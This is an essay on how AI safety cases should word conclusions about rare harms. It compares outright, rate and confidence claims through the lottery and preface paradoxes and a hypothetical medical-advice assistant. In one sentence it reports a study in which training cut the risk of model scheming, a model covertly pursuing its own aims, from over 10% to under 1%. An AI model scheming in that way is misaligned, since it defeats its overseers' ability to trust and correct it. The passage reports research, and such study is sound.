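# Whether AI safety cases should assert that a rare harm will not occur or state only its probability

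## What a safety case claims about a rare harm

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft. AI developers, governments and researchers are now working out how to write them for AI systems, including how to word the conclusion when a harm is grave but very rare.

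Suppose a company wants to release an assistant that answers medical questions from the public. People will have 100 million conversations with it a year, and the harm in question is advice that leads to a death. In its safety case, the company could claim that the assistant will not give such advice, or that fewer than one conversation in a million ends that way. It could also state how confident it is in either claim, such as 95%. Evidence that is good enough for one of these claims can fall far short for another.

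### The parts of a safety case

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, eight years after the Windscale reactor fire. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts that regulators were moving from prescribing rules to setting goals and requiring operators to show how their plants met them. Offshore oil and the railways followed after accidents in the late 1980s, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

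*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) puts the burden of proof on the developer by assuming that a system is unsafe until somebody argues convincingly otherwise. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems.) The paper divides a safety case into four parts. The objective sets what counts as safe enough. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. Evidence, such as test results or expert judgement, supports the smaller claims. The scope specifies which version of the model the case covers, who can access it, with what safeguards and for how long. In the paper's sketch of a case, anyone with a free account can use the model, and the objective is to keep the chance of its causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million a year.

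A safety case's top-level claim is the conclusion that the whole case is meant to support. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true/false statement about a property of some object, and most top-level claims take that form. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) is for developers who want to argue that a model lacks the ability to do serious damage through cyberattacks. Its top-level claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two claims support this conclusion. The first is that in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, the system would not help attackers who use conventional methods. The second is that the system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". "No risk" is a stronger claim than "no unacceptable risk", so the developer would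 have to establish more than the conclusion needs.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), which uses this template as its test case, points out that nobody can make such claims unequivocally in most practical safety cases. The reader still wants to know how likely the claims are to be true.

### Outright claims, rate claims and confidence statements

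An outright claim states that a harm will not occur within a given scope, without attaching a probability. An example is "The assistant will not give advice that leads to a death." A single death resulting from the assistant's advice within that scope would refute the claim.

A rate claim is a statement that the harm occurs less often than a given rate, such as once in a million conversations. In a year with 100 million conversations, exactly that rate would mean 100 deaths, so neither one death nor fifty would refute the claim.

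A confidence statement gives the probability that its author assigns to a claim of either kind. No single event can show whether that probability was well judged, since someone who was 95% sure and turned out wrong may have been right to be 95% sure. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who announces that tomorrow will be sunny all day. If one such forecast in twenty fails, the forecaster can add "and I am 95% confident", where the 95% describes how reliable the forecasts are. The comparison is helpful, but the forecaster has a long record to consult, and someone assessing a safety case for a new AI system against a very rare harm does not.

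A claim can be narrow whether it says that a harm will not occur or gives only the harm's probability. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that AI safety cases most commonly consist of conditional claims, which hold only under stated assumptions about, for example, the setting or the data. "The assistant will not give fatal advice to adults who ask about over-the-counter painkillers" is conditional because it covers only those adults and that subject, but it still says that the harm will not occur.

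The forms also combine. "We are 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million" attaches a probability to a rate claim, and so it contains two numbers that do different work. Barrett and colleagues write the overall belief that a deployed system will be safe as a function of two quantities: the probability of safety contained in the claim, and the confidence in the argument for it. They leave the function open. It has to stay open, because the answer also depends on how bad things are if the claim is false. Suppose that the company's remaining 5% of doubt all concerns the possibility that the true rate is one in a thousand. The chance that a given conversation leads to a death is then

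0.95 × (at most 1 in 1,000,000) + 0.05 × (1 in 1,000) ≈ at most 51 in 1,000,000,

or about fifty times the rate in the claim, nearly all of it from the 5%. If the doubt concerned only a rate of two in a million, it would hardly matter.

Developers therefore face a choice between two strategies that Barrett and colleagues describe. A developer can make a very strong claim, such as that the system poses no cyber risk, and accept lower confidence in the argument for it. Or the developer can claim only that the probability of harm above a given size is no more than a given percentage, and hope to be more confident in that claim.

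### Belief, and two kinds of uncertainty

Philosophers distinguish between credence and outright belief. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, such as a credence of 0.97 that the nine o'clock train will run. An outright belief is simply taking a statement to be true, as the same traveller does when they plan their morning around the train and give no thought to the other 3%. An outright claim is the natural way to express an outright belief, and a confidence statement expresses a credence. A rate claim can go with either, since the company may simply believe that the rate is below one in a million, or may consider this 95% probable. Philosophers dispute whether a high probability is ever enough to justify an outright belief, so outright belief may be more than a very high credence.

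In safety engineering, "confidence" usually means credence. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) define confidence in a claim as the assessor's subjective estimate of the probability that the claim is true. Assurance 2.0 is their method for building and examining safety cases. They insist that this estimate is a judgement, not a measurement, though an assessor can combine it with measurements such as a run of tests without failure. Barrett and colleagues, who apply the same method, at one point define confidence instead as the probability that the argument adequately supports the claim. The two probabilities can differ because a careless argument may have a true conclusion. An assessor who finds the argument worthless has therefore not shown that the system is dangerous.

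Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty in the world, and their example is how many sensors will fail during a mission. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the world, such as whether the evidence for some property of the system is conclusive. With the medical assistant, nobody can say which user will leave out a crucial symptom, or on what day. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and it would remain even if the company knew the exact long-run rate of fatal advice. The company also does not know whether its test questions resemble what the public will ask, but it can reduce this epistemic uncertainty with more work. A rate claim describes the aleatoric uncertainty, and a confidence statement attached to it describes the assessor's epistemic uncertainty.

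### Probability inside the claim or outside it

The distinction affects where a probability belongs in a safety case, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe two options. In an internal assessment, the probability is part of the top-level claim. For some nuclear systems, for example, the claim is about the probability that the system fails when needed. The evidence and the smaller claims must then be probabilistic too, and each step of the argument needs a theory for calculating the probability of the higher claim from those below it. In an external assessment, the top-level claim contains no probability (e.g. "the system is correct"), and the assessors work out separately how strongly they believe it. The methods for doing this are disputed. Bloomfield and Rushby think the two approaches could work together, with the claim covering uncertainty in the world and the external assessment covering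 uncertainty about the world.

Buhl and colleagues include the figure of one in ten million a year in the objective of their sketch. Separately, they ask the developer to explain how confident it is that each claim is true and that the system meets the objective.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, imagine a robotics firm that wants an AI coding agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. Suppose the top-level claim in such a firm's safety case were that the probability of unacceptable harm over three months is less than 1 in 10,000. A board member could still ask how sure anyone is of that figure, and the answer would be a second number that is not part of the claim.

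In aviation and car-making, a developer can also reach a number indirectly, by following a standard that sets how much assurance work each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI in 2025, so developers had to decide for themselves how much work was enough.

Developers do not have to use numbers in a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby mainly require the argument to be logically sound and its justification indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the conclusion. Even this, they add, does not amount to certainty. They give one example for using numbers and one against. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the words "fair chance" differently, which a figure might have prevented. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on figures for the risk while engineers had well-founded worries they had not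 quantified.

### Why "acceptably safe" does not mean that the harm will not occur

Safety engineers do not usually promise that nothing will go wrong. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) use their field's usual definition of risk, the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Some risk always remains. A nuclear plant, for example, inherently carries some chance of a radiological spill, however small. Regulators, users and developers have to decide how much of this residual risk they will tolerate. Feakins and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, in which a training method cut the risk of scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims) from over 10% to under 1%. On their reading, the developer may have to accept the remaining risk.

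Buhl and colleagues use "safe enough" and "does not pose unacceptable risk" interchangeably. They note that other industries often divide risk into bands. Risk in the top band is intolerable. In the middle band, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In the lowest band, the operator does not have to reduce the risk further.

For a rare harm, "deployment does not pose unacceptable risk" is a claim about a rate that leaves out the number, though it is worded as an outright claim. If a regulator tolerated 20 deaths a year from the medical assistant, the company could truthfully call it acceptably safe while expecting 19. Two readers can accept the same sentence with very different death tolls in mind. The literature leaves ample room for this. Lee and colleagues found that AI safety cases often fail to specify what counts as acceptable. Many argue that a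 system is "no worse than" some baseline without setting a threshold, or without saying whether the baseline was ever shown to be safe.

The usual notion of risk is hard to apply to the largest harms. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a system had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They think that ALARP eases the problem, because it lets a developer stop when further reduction would cost grossly more than it gained. But if the severity really is infinite, no finite cost is out of proportion to it, so it is hard to see how ALARP helps. The principle can still be applied as usual to terrible but finite harms, such as a death from bad medical advice.

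### What frontier safety cases have dropped

Feakins and colleagues argue that frontier AI researchers borrowed the name and prestige of safety cases but omitted much of the practice. They list thirteen documents from this literature, none of which had passed formal peer review.

Their main complaint is that frontier safety cases mostly justify a finished model at release, whereas in older practice a safety case begins with the design and lasts until the system goes out of service. They say an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because test aircraft did not crash. They grant that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the whole life of a system.

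The older practice also follows a fixed order. Engineers identify the hazards, remove those they can, and reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest. They keep a hazard log, a running record of what must still be dealt with. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it, with ALARP as the test. Engineers also derive specific safety requirements for the system from the obligations of their industry. Frontier developers cannot yet do this in the same way because the industry standards are missing. Feakins and colleagues see counterparts in AI companies' published evaluations and system cards (the reports that accompany a new model), but these do not cover the full process.

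Another departure, according to Habli and colleagues, is that frontier safety cases tend to examine what a model can do in isolation from any particular deployment. A rate must be based on something countable, such as conversations with a known group of users over a year, and there is nothing to count when a model is considered apart from its use. This makes it easier to write "The model cannot do this" than to state a rate.

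People outside AI research also claim outright that a harm will not occur. In the example argument that Feakins and colleagues give for a frontier system, the top-level goal is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Their process still requires someone to take responsibility for the residual risk. For the medical assistant, a person at the company would have to accept some number of expected deaths a year, and would need to know that number before signing.

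## The lottery paradox and claims about every use of a system

The person who signs off on the medical assistant expects it to cause some deaths each year, but any one conversation will almost certainly do no harm. It seems reasonable to simply believe that a given conversation will be harmless, and just as reasonable to believe the same of every other conversation. Someone who combines all those beliefs believes that nobody will die. Philosophers have argued about this kind of reasoning since around 1960, mostly using lottery tickets as the example.

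### From one losing ticket to a contradiction

The philosopher Henry Kyburg presented the lottery paradox at a logic meeting in 1959 and published it two years later in the middle of his book *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief*, which had no index (Makinson, *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, 2012).

The paradox comes from combining three principles. Under the Lockean thesis, it is rational to believe a proposition outright exactly when one's rational credence in it exceeds some threshold t below 1. Under conjunction closure, anyone who rationally believes each of several propositions may rationally believe their conjunction. Under consistency, nobody can rationally believe a contradiction.

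Now take a fair lottery with n tickets, exactly one of which will win.

1. The probability that ticket 1 loses is 1 − 1/n. This is greater than t whenever n is greater than 1/(1 − t).
2. In a lottery of that size, the Lockean thesis makes it rational to believe that ticket 1 will lose. The same goes for ticket 2 and every other ticket.
3. By conjunction closure, it is rational to believe that all the tickets will lose.
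4. It is also rational to believe that one ticket will win, since this is certain.
5. By conjunction closure again, it is rational to believe that every ticket will lose and one will win, which is a contradiction.

Raising the threshold does not avoid the paradox, because a larger lottery produces it again. A lottery with 101 tickets is enough for a threshold of 0.99, and one with 1,000,001 tickets is enough for 0.999999. Kyburg later used a lottery with a million tickets and remarked that if probability alone is ever enough to justify accepting a statement, it should be enough here.

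### Which claims about the medical assistant run into trouble

An AI assistant's conversations differ from a lottery because no death is guaranteed, but the arithmetic is similar. Suppose that each conversation leads to a death with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that N conversations are all harmless is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−Np). With 100 million conversations a year, this chance depends heavily on p.

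| | Rate of 1 in 10 million | Rate of 1 in 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given conversation is harmless | 0.9999999 | 0.9999999999 |
| Expected deaths in a year | 10 | 0.01 |
| Chance of a year without a death | about 0.00005 | about 0.99 |
| Is the rate below 1 in a million? | Yes | Yes |

The first claim is "This use is safe". With a threshold of 95%, the Lockean thesis allows the company to believe this of any given conversation, at either rate of harm. But if the company tells every user "this conversation will not harm you", it makes 100 million statements a year and, at the higher rate, expects ten of them to be false.

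The two rates give different results for the claim that every use is safe. At 1 in 10 million, conjunction closure permits the company to believe that the whole year will be harmless, but the Lockean thesis forbids it because the probability is only 0.00005. The thesis also requires the company to believe that somebody will die, since that is 99.995% probable. The full contradiction therefore arises even though no death is certain, and it arises quickly. The chance that every conversation so far was harmless drops below 95% after about two days of use, and the chance that at least one was fatal rises above 95% after about 110 days.

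At 1 in 10 billion, the company can believe both that each conversation will be harmless and that the whole year will be. The principles do not conflict over one year, but they would after a little over five, when the chance of no deaths falls below 95%. An outright claim about every use therefore needs an end date and a limit on the number of uses, and the company has to recalculate if the assistant becomes more popular.

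The claim that a system's rate of harm is below one in a million is a single proposition, so a company can reach it without combining 100 million beliefs about individual uses. If the rate stays the same, the claim is as likely to be true after a billion conversations as after ten. The company still needs evidence for the rate, such as a sufficient number of harm-free tests.

The figures assume that fatal answers occur independently. They could instead come in clusters, for example if the assistant gives the same wrong dose to everyone who asks about a certain drug. At the same average rate, a year without deaths would then be more likely, and a bad year would be worse. The figure for a single conversation is also an average. Someone asking whether to mix two sedatives has a higher chance of harm than someone asking about hay fever.

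### The preface paradox and long safety cases

David Makinson found a related paradox in the preface to a textbook on the foundations of mathematics, whose author took the blame for the errors "to be found herein". *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) points out that such an author believes each statement in his book, or he would not have written it. If readers have corrected his earlier books, he also has good reason to believe that the new one contains a mistake. All these beliefs seem rational, but they cannot all be true.

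A lottery has known probabilities and interchangeable tickets, and nobody can identify the winning ticket by thinking harder. The statements in a book are about different things, and the author has separate evidence for each. He expects a mistake because of his own record, and does not need to know any probabilities. He can also check the statements and correct any errors he finds, whereas a ticket holder has nothing to look for.

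Makinson tentatively distinguished between each belief in a set being rational and the set itself being rational. The preface shows only that each belief is rational. He accepted the unwelcome consequence that the author must change some beliefs to have a rational set, although none of them is irrational by itself.

A long safety case resembles such a book. The medical assistant's case might include the claims that the test questions are similar to what the public asks, that the doctors who graded the answers can recognise dangerous advice, and that the company released the same version it tested. The company has good evidence for each claim. But the assessors have found errors in other safety cases, so they have reason to expect one here.

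Suppose that each subclaim is 99% probable, that the subclaims are independent and that the threshold for belief is again 95%. With five subclaims, the probability that all are true is 95.1%, just high enough. With six, it is 94.1%, and the assessors may no longer believe that all are true. With 300, it is 4.9%, so the assessors should believe each subclaim but also believe that at least one is false.

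A false subclaim, such as a small mistake about the test procedure, does not necessarily make the assistant dangerous, and the top-level claim could still be true. But if the argument needs every subclaim to be true, one false subclaim means that it no longer gives assessors enough reason to believe the top-level claim. The logical soundness that Bloomfield and Rushby require is therefore not enough when there are many premises, even if each is well supported.

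The same problem arises when someone accepts many rate claims. A regulator who accepts 300 independent rate claims for different products, each with 99% confidence, should expect about three to be false.

### Giving up conjunction closure

Kyburg rejected conjunction closure and called the insistence on it in all contexts "conjunctivitis". Richard Foley, who gave the Lockean thesis its name, also kept the threshold and accepted that rational beliefs can be jointly inconsistent. On this view, the company can rationally believe of each conversation that it is harmless, and also believe that some conversation will be fatal, but it cannot rationally conclude that all of them are harmless.

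Douven and Williamson (2006), in *Generalizing the Lottery Paradox*, report that most philosophers find this too drastic, though David Christensen and others have sided with Kyburg. They also explain why closure is hard to give up. Suppose a claim is acceptable when it follows from the evidence by good reasoning, including reasoning that falls short of proof. People normally use earlier conclusions as premises for further ones, and a chain of reasoning would be little use if they could not. If they can, conjunction closure holds. A safety case is such a chain, so anyone who drops closure has to explain how its earlier conclusions can still support later ones.

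Assessors can combine claims if they keep track of the doubt in each. Makinson proposes keeping conjunction as a "lossy" rule, which loses some probability with each use, but by an amount that people can calculate. The simplest bound is that the doubt in the combined claim is at most the sum of the doubts in its parts. If each of six subclaims is 99% probable, all six together are at least 94% probable, whether or not they are independent. If each of 100 million conversations has a one in 10 billion chance of being fatal, the chance that any of them is fatal is at most 1%, even if fatal answers come in clusters.

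The same arithmetic helps with another worry about giving up closure, which is that if rational beliefs can contradict each other, a contradiction in a safety case may not reveal an error. With a threshold of 95%, twenty or fewer beliefs cannot contradict each other and all be above the threshold, because their probabilities of being false would have to add up to at least 100%, and each is below 5%. A contradiction among three claims in a safety case is therefore definitely an error, though one that takes 300 claims to produce may not be.

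Makinson also discusses a "quick and dirty" alternative, which he says has some appeal among computer scientists who work on inference for AI. Once a conclusion's probability is above the threshold, the reasoner treats it as certain until forced to retract it, and so may combine it with other conclusions. This is convenient for someone who cannot do the probability calculation, but he considers it foolhardy for anyone who can. A safety review would be using this method if it checked off 300 subclaims one by one and then declared the top-level claim established.

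So without conjunction closure, a company could assert each subclaim of its safety case outright, and could say of any given conversation that it will be harmless. To say anything about all the subclaims or all the conversations together, it would have to calculate a probability. If that probability was high enough, the company could assert the combined claim outright too.

### Refusing to believe that a ticket will lose

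Another answer is to keep conjunction closure and deny that a high probability is always enough for belief. The holder of ticket 1 should then think that the ticket will very probably lose, without believing outright that it will lose. Before the draw, many people hesitate to say that they know a ticket will lose, however large the lottery is.

A very strict version of this answer is to believe nothing that is less than certain. Kyburg replied in 1963 that people would then have almost no beliefs about the world. A safety case would also have almost nothing to assert, since even the claim "the doctors can recognise dangerous advice" is not certain.

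Most versions are more selective. They treat high probability as a good reason to believe a proposition unless something disqualifies it, and they try to find a disqualifier that applies to lottery tickets but to little else. If that worked, a safety case could assert that its graders are competent, because it has evidence about those particular graders. But it could not assert that a given conversation is harmless only because nearly all conversations are, and would have to give the rate instead. This seemingly sensible division does not resolve the preface paradox. Each of the 300 subclaims has its own evidence, so the disqualifier would not apply to them, and the company would still be entitled to conjoin them.

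### Why a purely formal rule fails

Douven and Williamson examined several proposals for such a disqualifier. John Pollock's, slightly simplified, disqualifies any proposition that belongs to a set of highly probable propositions that cannot all be true, but would be consistent if any one of them were removed. In a lottery, the propositions that each ticket will lose form such a set together with the certainty that one will win. Sharon Ryan's proposal disqualifies every member of a set whose members are each above the threshold but whose conjunction is not. Her rule also covers preface cases, but it would disqualify all six subclaims in the safety case with six independent subclaims at 99%, since their conjunction is below 95%.

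Pollock's rule disqualifies far more than he intended. For example, the claim "the doctors can recognise dangerous advice" may be above the threshold but not certain. For each ticket in a large fair lottery, we can form the statement "either the doctors cannot recognise dangerous advice, or this ticket will lose". Each statement is highly probable, because the ticket will very probably lose. But if the doctors can recognise dangerous advice, the statements together imply that every ticket will lose, which is false. The claim about the doctors therefore belongs to a set of highly probable propositions that cannot all be true, and Pollock's rule disqualifies it. The same argument applies to any claim with a probability below 1, so the rule permits belief only in certainties. Douven and Williamson show that Ryan's proposal and an earlier one of Douven's fail in the same way.

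The paper then proves that no patch to these rules can work if the resulting rule is purely formal, meaning that it uses only logic, set theory and probability. Suppose a formal rule permits belief in "the die will not show ten" for a fair ten-sided die, which is 90% probable. Swapping the labels "ten" and "one" leaves all the probabilities and logical relations the same, so the rule must also permit belief in "the die will not show one", and likewise for every other number. By conjunction closure, it permits the belief that the die will show no number at all. The same proof works for any finite set of equally probable possibilities. If a formal rule ever permits belief in something uncertain, and conjunction closure holds, it permits belief in a contradiction.

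Restricting closure to consistent conjunctions does not help much. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets, a believer could still conjoin the claims that each of the first 999 tickets will lose. Since one ticket must win, the believer would conclude that ticket 1,000 will win, which has a probability of one in a thousand.

The theorem's main limit is that it assumes finitely many, equally probable possibilities. Douven and Williamson reply that a good solution should at least handle the simple cases, and they prove an approximate version for infinite sets. Smith, in *A Generalised Lottery Paradox for Infinite Probability Spaces*, argues that a very similar argument works under much weaker assumptions. *The Lottery Paradox Generalized?*, a critical reply, grants the objections to the particular proposals but denies that the theorem generalises them or has the force Douven and Williamson claim. It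 says they have instead precisely described the propositions in lotteries with equal chances, and that these propositions are not rationally acceptable.

Even on that reading, the theorem is a problem for a company that wants a mechanical policy, such as "assert any claim with a probability above 99.9% unless it conflicts with other claims we make". A policy based only on numbers and logical relations will treat equally probable tickets alike, and equally probable conversations alike. To distinguish the claim about the doctors from the claim about a random conversation, the policy must also depend on what the evidence is and how it bears on the claim. Douven and Williamson suggest that notions such as knowledge or similarity might provide this distinction, though they do not promise that any of them will.

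### Beliefs that survive new information

Hannes Leitgeb, in *The Stability of Belief* (2017), keeps all three principles by letting the threshold vary from case to case. On his theory, a proposition is stable if its probability stays above one half when the believer learns anything consistent with it. The believer chooses one stable proposition as their strongest belief and believes exactly what follows from it. Their beliefs are therefore consistent and closed under conjunction, because they all follow from one consistent proposition. The probability of that strongest belief serves as the Lockean threshold.

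When the number of possibilities is finite, a belief is stable if each possibility it leaves open is more probable than all the possibilities it excludes put together. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets, the belief that ticket 1 will lose excludes one possibility, that ticket 1 wins, which has a probability of 0.001. Each remaining possibility, that a particular other ticket wins, has the same probability, so the belief is unstable. If the ticket holder distinguishes only two possibilities, that ticket 1 wins and that it loses, the same belief is stable, because losing has a probability of 0.999 and winning has a probability of 0.001.

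What one may believe thus depends on how one divides up the possibilities. For the medical assistant with a rate of 1 in 10 million, the test gives these results:

- If the company looks at one conversation and asks only whether it will be fatal, it may believe that it will be harmless.
- If the company asks how many people will die this year, it may believe that at least 1 and at most 22 will. No narrower belief about the number is stable.
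- If the company distinguishes every possible list of fatal conversations, it may believe only that the 100 million conversations will not all be fatal.

With the full lists, the company may not even believe that somebody will die, although this is 99.995% probable. Each list is so improbable that ruling out almost any possibility would rule out too much.

At a rate of 1 in 10 billion, the possibility that nobody dies this year has a probability of 99%, and all the other lists combined have 1%. The belief that nobody will die is then stable even with the finest division of the possibilities. A safety case could therefore assert that no conversation this year will lead to a death, and the claim about each single conversation would follow. Leitgeb's theory is also consistent with the theorem about formal rules. Stability is a formal property, so it permits belief only in certainties when all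 the possibilities are equally probable, but here one is far more probable than the rest.

Leitgeb accepts that belief depends on the division, and regards this as dependence on context. That seems tolerable for one person thinking about one question, but it is more awkward for a safety case, which a developer writes and a regulator, a board and perhaps the public read. At 1 in 10 million, the developer could consider conversations one at a time and assert that each is harmless, while the regulator considered the total number of deaths and believed that there would be some. Both would be following the theory correctly. They could agree on a division beforehand, but that agreement would then determine much of what the safety case may assert.

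Günther (2025), in *Probability of Guilt*, uses the theory to argue that a court should find a defendant guilty exactly when it is rational to believe the defendant is guilty. A regulator could adopt a similar rule for outright claims about safety, but it would have to choose the possibilities itself rather than leave that to the company seeking approval.

### Doing without outright belief

Richard Jeffrey thought that people could do without outright belief and use probabilities "all the way down". Without outright belief, the lottery paradox does not arise. Each ticket has a small chance of winning and one of them certainly will, and these statements are consistent. It is also consistent to say that a single conversation has a 0.9999999 chance of being harmless and that a whole year of conversations has a 0.00005 chance.

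Jeffrey extended this to evidence. Under the usual rule for updating probabilities, a person becomes certain of whatever they learn. Jeffrey gave the example of someone who glimpses a cloth by candlelight and comes to think it more probable that the cloth is green, without becoming certain. His rule calculates the new probability of any other claim by averaging its old probabilities given each possible colour, weighted by the new probabilities of the colours.

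Jeffrey's rule suits the uncertain evidence in a safety case. Suppose a doctor reads one of the assistant's answers in a hurry and thinks it 70% likely that the dose is wrong. The company thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant has a general problem with doses if this one is wrong, and a 10% chance if it is right. Its new probability for a general problem is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. No one has to accept that the answer was wrong to reach this figure. Douven and Williamson doubt that the rule matters much to what people ought to believe, but they acknowledge that one of their proofs does not cover it.

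This approach is difficult because it needs so much information. If 300 subclaims are each 99% probable, the probability that all are true could be anything from 0 to 99%, depending on how the errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, it is 4.9%. If the subclaims could only be false all together, because of one underlying mistake, it is 99%. The company has to estimate these correlations as well as the individual probabilities, and it may have very little evidence to base them on. In everyday life, people avoid this work by believing most things outright and reasoning from there.

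Jeffrey held, against Richard Rudner, that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. On his view, even at a rate of 1 in 10 billion, a safety case would report a 99% chance of a year without deaths rather than assert that the assistant will kill no one. At 1 in 10 million, it would report ten expected deaths. The people who decide on the release would use these probabilities to weigh the expected deaths against the good the assistant does.

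## Whether statistics alone can justify outright belief

Someone with one ticket in a lottery of a million tickets usually does not claim to know that it will lose. Once the newspaper prints a different winning number, the same person says they know they lost and throws the ticket away. But newspapers sometimes print wrong numbers, possibly more often than once in a million times. If so, people claim to know they lost when they are more likely to be wrong than they were before the draw.

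Jeffrey did not need to solve this puzzle because his theory did not rely on outright belief. The puzzle matters to anyone who wants a safety case to assert that a harm will not occur, because a long record of harmless conversations looks more like knowing the odds of a lottery than like reading the result in a newspaper.

Martin Smith, in *What Else Justification Could Be* (2010), gives a version with two lotteries. Bob has one of a hundred tickets in a community lottery and one of a million in a national lottery. He watched the community draw on television and heard the announcer read out somebody else's number. The national draw has also taken place, but Bob has not seen it yet. He can say "I lost the community lottery", but about the national one he should say only that he has almost certainly lost. Yet Smith finds it very plausible that Bob is more likely to be wrong about the community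 lottery, because announcers can misread tickets.

### Asserting only what one knows

One explanation is that people should assert only what they know, and that nobody knows a ticket has lost from the odds alone. Philosophers call this rule the knowledge norm of assertion. Timothy Williamson, Douven's co-author on the theorem about formal rules, defended it in *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000), and John Hawthorne used lotteries to support it in *Knowledge and Lotteries* (2004). The argument goes roughly like this:

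1. It is wrong to tell someone flatly "Your ticket did not win" on the basis of the odds. Williamson adds that the listener could fairly resent it on finding out that there was no other basis.
2. This remains true however many tickets there are, so no probability below 1 is enough for an assertion.
3. On Williamson's theory, whatever a person knows is part of their evidence, and therefore has a probability of 1 given that evidence.
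4. So people should assert only what they know.

The theory also solves Bob's puzzle quickly. Bob knows that he lost the community lottery, so for him the probability that he lost it is 1, while the probability that he lost the national lottery is lower. Smith finds this unsatisfying because the probability is higher only on the assumption that Bob knows, which is what needed explaining. He then changes the story so that Bob won the community lottery, but the announcer hallucinated a different number. Bob does not know that he lost, because he did not lose, but it seems just as reasonable for him to say that he lost and throw away the ticket. Smith concludes that the argument leaves out the possibility of a standard for assertion that is weaker than knowledge but is not a probability threshold.

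Under the knowledge norm, the company may write "The assistant will not give advice that leads to a death" about its medical assistant only if it knows this. If the assistant's advice then leads to a death, the company did not know it, and so broke the norm however careful it had been. The norm does allow the company to assert that such a death is improbable, if it knows that.

### Nelkin's account and normic support

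Dana Nelkin (2000), in *The lottery paradox, knowledge and rationality*, separates a paradox about what people know from one about what they can rationally believe. She answers both by arguing that purely statistical grounds lack a causal or explanatory link to the fact believed. Someone who checks the winning number in a newspaper and concludes that their ticket lost has such a link, because the draw led the newspaper to print that number and the printed number led to the belief. The odds have no such link to the result, since they would be the same whichever ticket had won. Douven, in *Nelkin on the lottery paradox* (2003), objects that she has not shown her solution to be more general than those of Ryan and Laurence Bonjour, which she criticised as too closely tailored to lotteries.

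Smith adapts one of Nelkin's examples. A man sets up his computer so that a random number determines the background colour whenever he turns it on. One of the million possible numbers makes it red, and the rest make it blue. He turns the computer on and goes into the next room. Bruce, who knows nothing about the random numbers, walks up to the computer, sees a blue screen and believes that it is blue. For the man, the probability of blue is 99.9999%. For Bruce it is presumably lower, since he could be hallucinating, or a coloured light could be shining on the screen. Smith thinks that Bruce is nevertheless justified in believing outright that the screen is blue, while the man is justified in believing only that this is overwhelmingly likely.

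The two cases differ in whether an error would need a special explanation. If the screen looks blue to Bruce but is really red, something must explain the error, such as a hallucination or strange lighting. No such explanation is needed if the computer picked the one red number, because that number was as likely to be picked as any other.

Smith defines normic support using possible worlds (complete ways things could be), ranked by how normal they are. A person's evidence normically supports a claim exactly when the claim is true in all the most normal worlds among those where the evidence is true.

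Bruce's evidence is that the screen looks blue to him. In the most normal worlds where this is so, his eyes and the lighting are fine and the screen is blue. Worlds where it looks blue but is red are less normal, so his evidence gives normic support to his belief that it is blue. The owner's evidence is that there is a 99.9999% chance of blue. The most normal worlds where this is true include some in which the red number came up, so the owner's evidence gives no normic support to the belief that the screen is blue, and adding more blue numbers would not change that.

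An outcome can be "normal" here without being frequent. Suppose Tim would get home by six every day if roadworks did not keep delaying him. Smith thinks there is a sense in which Tim is normally home by six, even if he has been late for weeks, because the roadworks explain each late arrival.

In 2010, Smith proposed normic support as a necessary condition for justified belief. By 2016, according to *Justification knowledge and normality* (2020), he held that it was also sufficient. On either view, nobody is justified in believing that a given ticket will lose, so the lottery paradox does not arise. In *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified*, Smith recommends denying that such beliefs are justified rather than giving up closure. The theorem that no purely formal rule can solve the paradox does not apply to his rule, because its ranking of worlds depends on what explains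 what, which probabilities and logic do not settle.

### Two grounds for a claim about the medical assistant

Suppose the company wants to assert that the assistant will not issue a prescription that kills someone. One possible ground is a record of ten million conversations in which the assistant could issue prescriptions and no one died. Another is that the company built the assistant without access to the prescribing system, so only a doctor can issue a prescription.

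If the assistant issued a fatal prescription despite being designed to have no access, there would have to be an explanation. Perhaps an engineer connected the wrong system, or somebody gave the assistant a doctor's password. The design therefore normically supports the company's claim. It does not support the broader claim that the assistant will never give fatal advice, since the assistant can still tell a user to take too many painkillers.

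If the ten million conversations are the only evidence, it is harder to say whether a death would need a special explanation. Hawthorne raises a similar difficulty about heart attacks. Excellent statistics show that a person who seems healthy will probably not have a fatal heart attack soon, but some such people do. If the odds cannot justify believing that a lottery ticket will lose, it is unclear how statistics can justify believing that a healthy friend will be alive next week. Smith replies that we do not regard health as a lottery. We look for an explanation when a healthy person drops dead, but not when they stay alive.

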